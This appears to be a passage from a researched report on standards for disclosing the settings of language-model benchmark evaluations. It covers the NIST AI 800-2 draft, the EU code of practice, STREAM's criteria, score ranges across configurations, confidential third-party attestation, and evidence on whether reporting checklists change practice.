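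NIST released the initial public draft of its guidance, *NIST AI 800-2 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The practices, which NIST describes as voluntary, cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement of the draft does not list individual settings, so it can't be compared field by field with the other standards.

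The draft focuses on measuring capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to other kinds of behaviour, according to its introduction as quoted in a comment from Princeton. The comment recommends that NIST make reliability a separate objective of evaluation, alongside accuracy. The draft may still be the current version. NIST's news page listed no final version in December 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page also omitted the draft's announcement.

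The AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the international guidance cited earlier, leaves a gap for safety scores because it excludes tests of safeguards, even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes tests of agents, for which it refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents. The network is the group of governments that ran the 2024 pilot. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members renamed it to reflect a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable measurement.

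Studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task need their own standards. STREAM offers only preliminary advice on them, because they raise questions about recruiting participants and designing tasks that benchmarks do not. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft on such studies on 24 November, and comments are open until 22 February 2027.

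### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding rule, although signing it is voluntary. Its record-keeping rule, described in the previous section, gives developers a reason to record their settings, but they can leave judge prompts and token limits out of the high-level summaries they publish.

Staufer and colleagues rated the EU's rules much more favourably. They checked 21 governance documents for nine features of good audit reporting, and the EU's rules were one of only two entries with all nine. However, they scored the AI Act together with the third draft of the code, not the final version. They also gave a document credit for a feature even if it only recommended that evaluators report it, and the features concern the context of an audit more than its settings. The rating is therefore not evidence that the final code requires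 developers to publish their settings.

### Reporting a range

An evaluator can also run the test under several configurations and publish the range of scores. The network behind the 2024 pilot adopted this approach, and STREAM encourages it too. One of STREAM's criteria is that evaluators report results under major variations in the test conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that they tested none.

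McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with invented scores for one model:

| Scaffolding | Resource limits | Sampling | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Average of 5 runs | 47.3% |
| Additional | Standard | Average of 5 runs | 52.6% |
| Additional | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% |

In another invented example, the same paper treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If that threshold applied here, a developer could rule out the ability by publishing only the first row, but not by publishing all three. The last row changes both the resource limits and the sampling, so readers can't tell which change raised the score above 60%.

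A range can also help readers compare two reports, because the quick test described earlier uses each model's spread. If two developers published their spreads over the same set of configurations, readers could use them even if the developers kept the exact prompts secret.

The main burden of testing settings is computation. Suppose an evaluator wants to try three values for each of five settings on a 400-question test. Trying every combination takes 3⁵ = 243 runs, or 97,200 responses. Changing one setting at a time takes only 11 runs, or 4,400 responses, but misses problems that arise when two settings are incompatible, as in Verma's near-chance score on MMLU.

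Varying the scoring takes much less compute than varying the generation, because the evaluator can score saved responses again. If two of the five settings are the extraction rule and the judge prompt, all 243 combinations need only 27 runs of the tested model, though the judge still has to give a verdict on every combination. Long agent tasks take far more compute to repeat. OpenAI's cyber range already needs 300 runs per model, so five configurations would take 1,500.

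Ranges also include chance variation. In the comparison of APIs and chatbots, two identical API runs gave different marks on 3.1% of questions. At that rate, the scores from 12 identical runs of a 400-question test would typically span about 2 points. A published range of 2 points over 12 configurations would therefore not be evidence that the settings had any effect.

A narrow range can also come from testing nearly identical configurations. Evaluators who publish a range therefore still need to disclose their settings, although a general description of what varied may be enough when the details are sensitive.

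### Complete reports of bad tests

Disclosure does not fix a flawed test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a model report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests and its conclusions about risk are badly flawed, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

Disclosure lets other people find flaws, such as a token limit that cuts off many responses. This depends on readers having the time and knowledge to notice them, and interviewees told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level.

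Developers might also use a high completeness score for show. STREAM tries to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, it asks about the question-writers' expertise and whether someone independent reviewed the answers, rather than whether a report describes how the test was developed. Five people also used a late draft to grade two model reports, after which the wording was clarified.

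The scoring still lets a developer that never compared its judge with human markers get full credit on that criterion by briefly explaining why not. The same applies to a developer that tried no other test conditions. This is reasonable for a measure of openness, because readers learn what is missing, but two reports with the same total can describe very different tests. The total also gives the number of test questions as much weight as the description of elicitation.

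Publishing the grade for each criterion without the total would be better, because readers could then check the settings that matter for the claim at hand. Even a high total is not sufficient for McCaslin and colleagues, who think a report without full credit on every criterion gives outsiders too little to scrutinise the tests independently. The ISED post notes that overly rigid formats can also encourage gaming. No format can ensure that a developer's disclosures are true. Staufer and colleagues note that other industries deal with this problem through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action.

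### Confidential disclosure

Some details are too dangerous to publish. STREAM allows a developer to leave them out of the public report without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. The developer must state in the report that it has shared this specific information, and the third party must provide an *attestation*, a statement about what it saw. STREAM also allows redacted questions and judge prompts, as long as a redacted question still shows how complex the task is.

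The ISED post recommends a similar arrangement for three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer gets the detailed findings it needs to fix weaknesses. An evaluator can explain how a dangerous set of questions was built and checked, and provide harmless examples, instead of publishing the set itself.

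This answers much of the secrecy objection and could also help readers compare reports. A third party that had seen two developers' settings could confirm that they used the same rubric, judge prompt and number of attempts, without revealing any of them. A statement that the elicitation was "adequate" would be much less useful, because readers would have to accept the third party's judgement without knowing its standard.

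Attestation depends on a third party with the expertise to assess the material and enough independence to report problems. The third party also needs access, and Staufer and colleagues point out that outside auditors of private models get it only if the developer agrees. A developer could withhold details or choose a friendly reviewer. The attestation should therefore identify the reviewer, disclose who paid for the review, and list what the reviewer saw.

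### Whether checklists change practice

There is no good evidence yet that any of these standards improves the reporting of evaluation settings. The radiology audit described earlier covered too short a period after TRIPOD-LLM's publication to show the checklist's effect.

Evidence on the uptake of reporting standards is mixed. McCaslin and colleagues describe them as widely adopted at machine-learning conferences and name the reproducibility checklist introduced at NeurIPS in 2019 as perhaps the most successful. But Reuel and colleagues consider that documentation evaluators must fill in by hand has failed to gain wide adoption. Both can be right if researchers complete a checklist only when a conference requires it. Even high uptake would not show that papers became more informative, because it measures only whether researchers filled in the form.

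Publicly scoring developers on disclosure does not guarantee that they disclose more, either. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor. The rating covers much more than evaluation settings, and developers might have disclosed even less without it.

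The VERSIO-AI checklist can't have caused the small rise in full disclosure that the Frontier Lag audit found, because it was developed in response to that audit. Its developers plan to repeat the audit in the second quarter of 2028, and they acknowledge that linking any change in disclosure to the checklist would take a separate study. That study could compare journals that adopt the checklist with similar journals that don't, before and after adoption.
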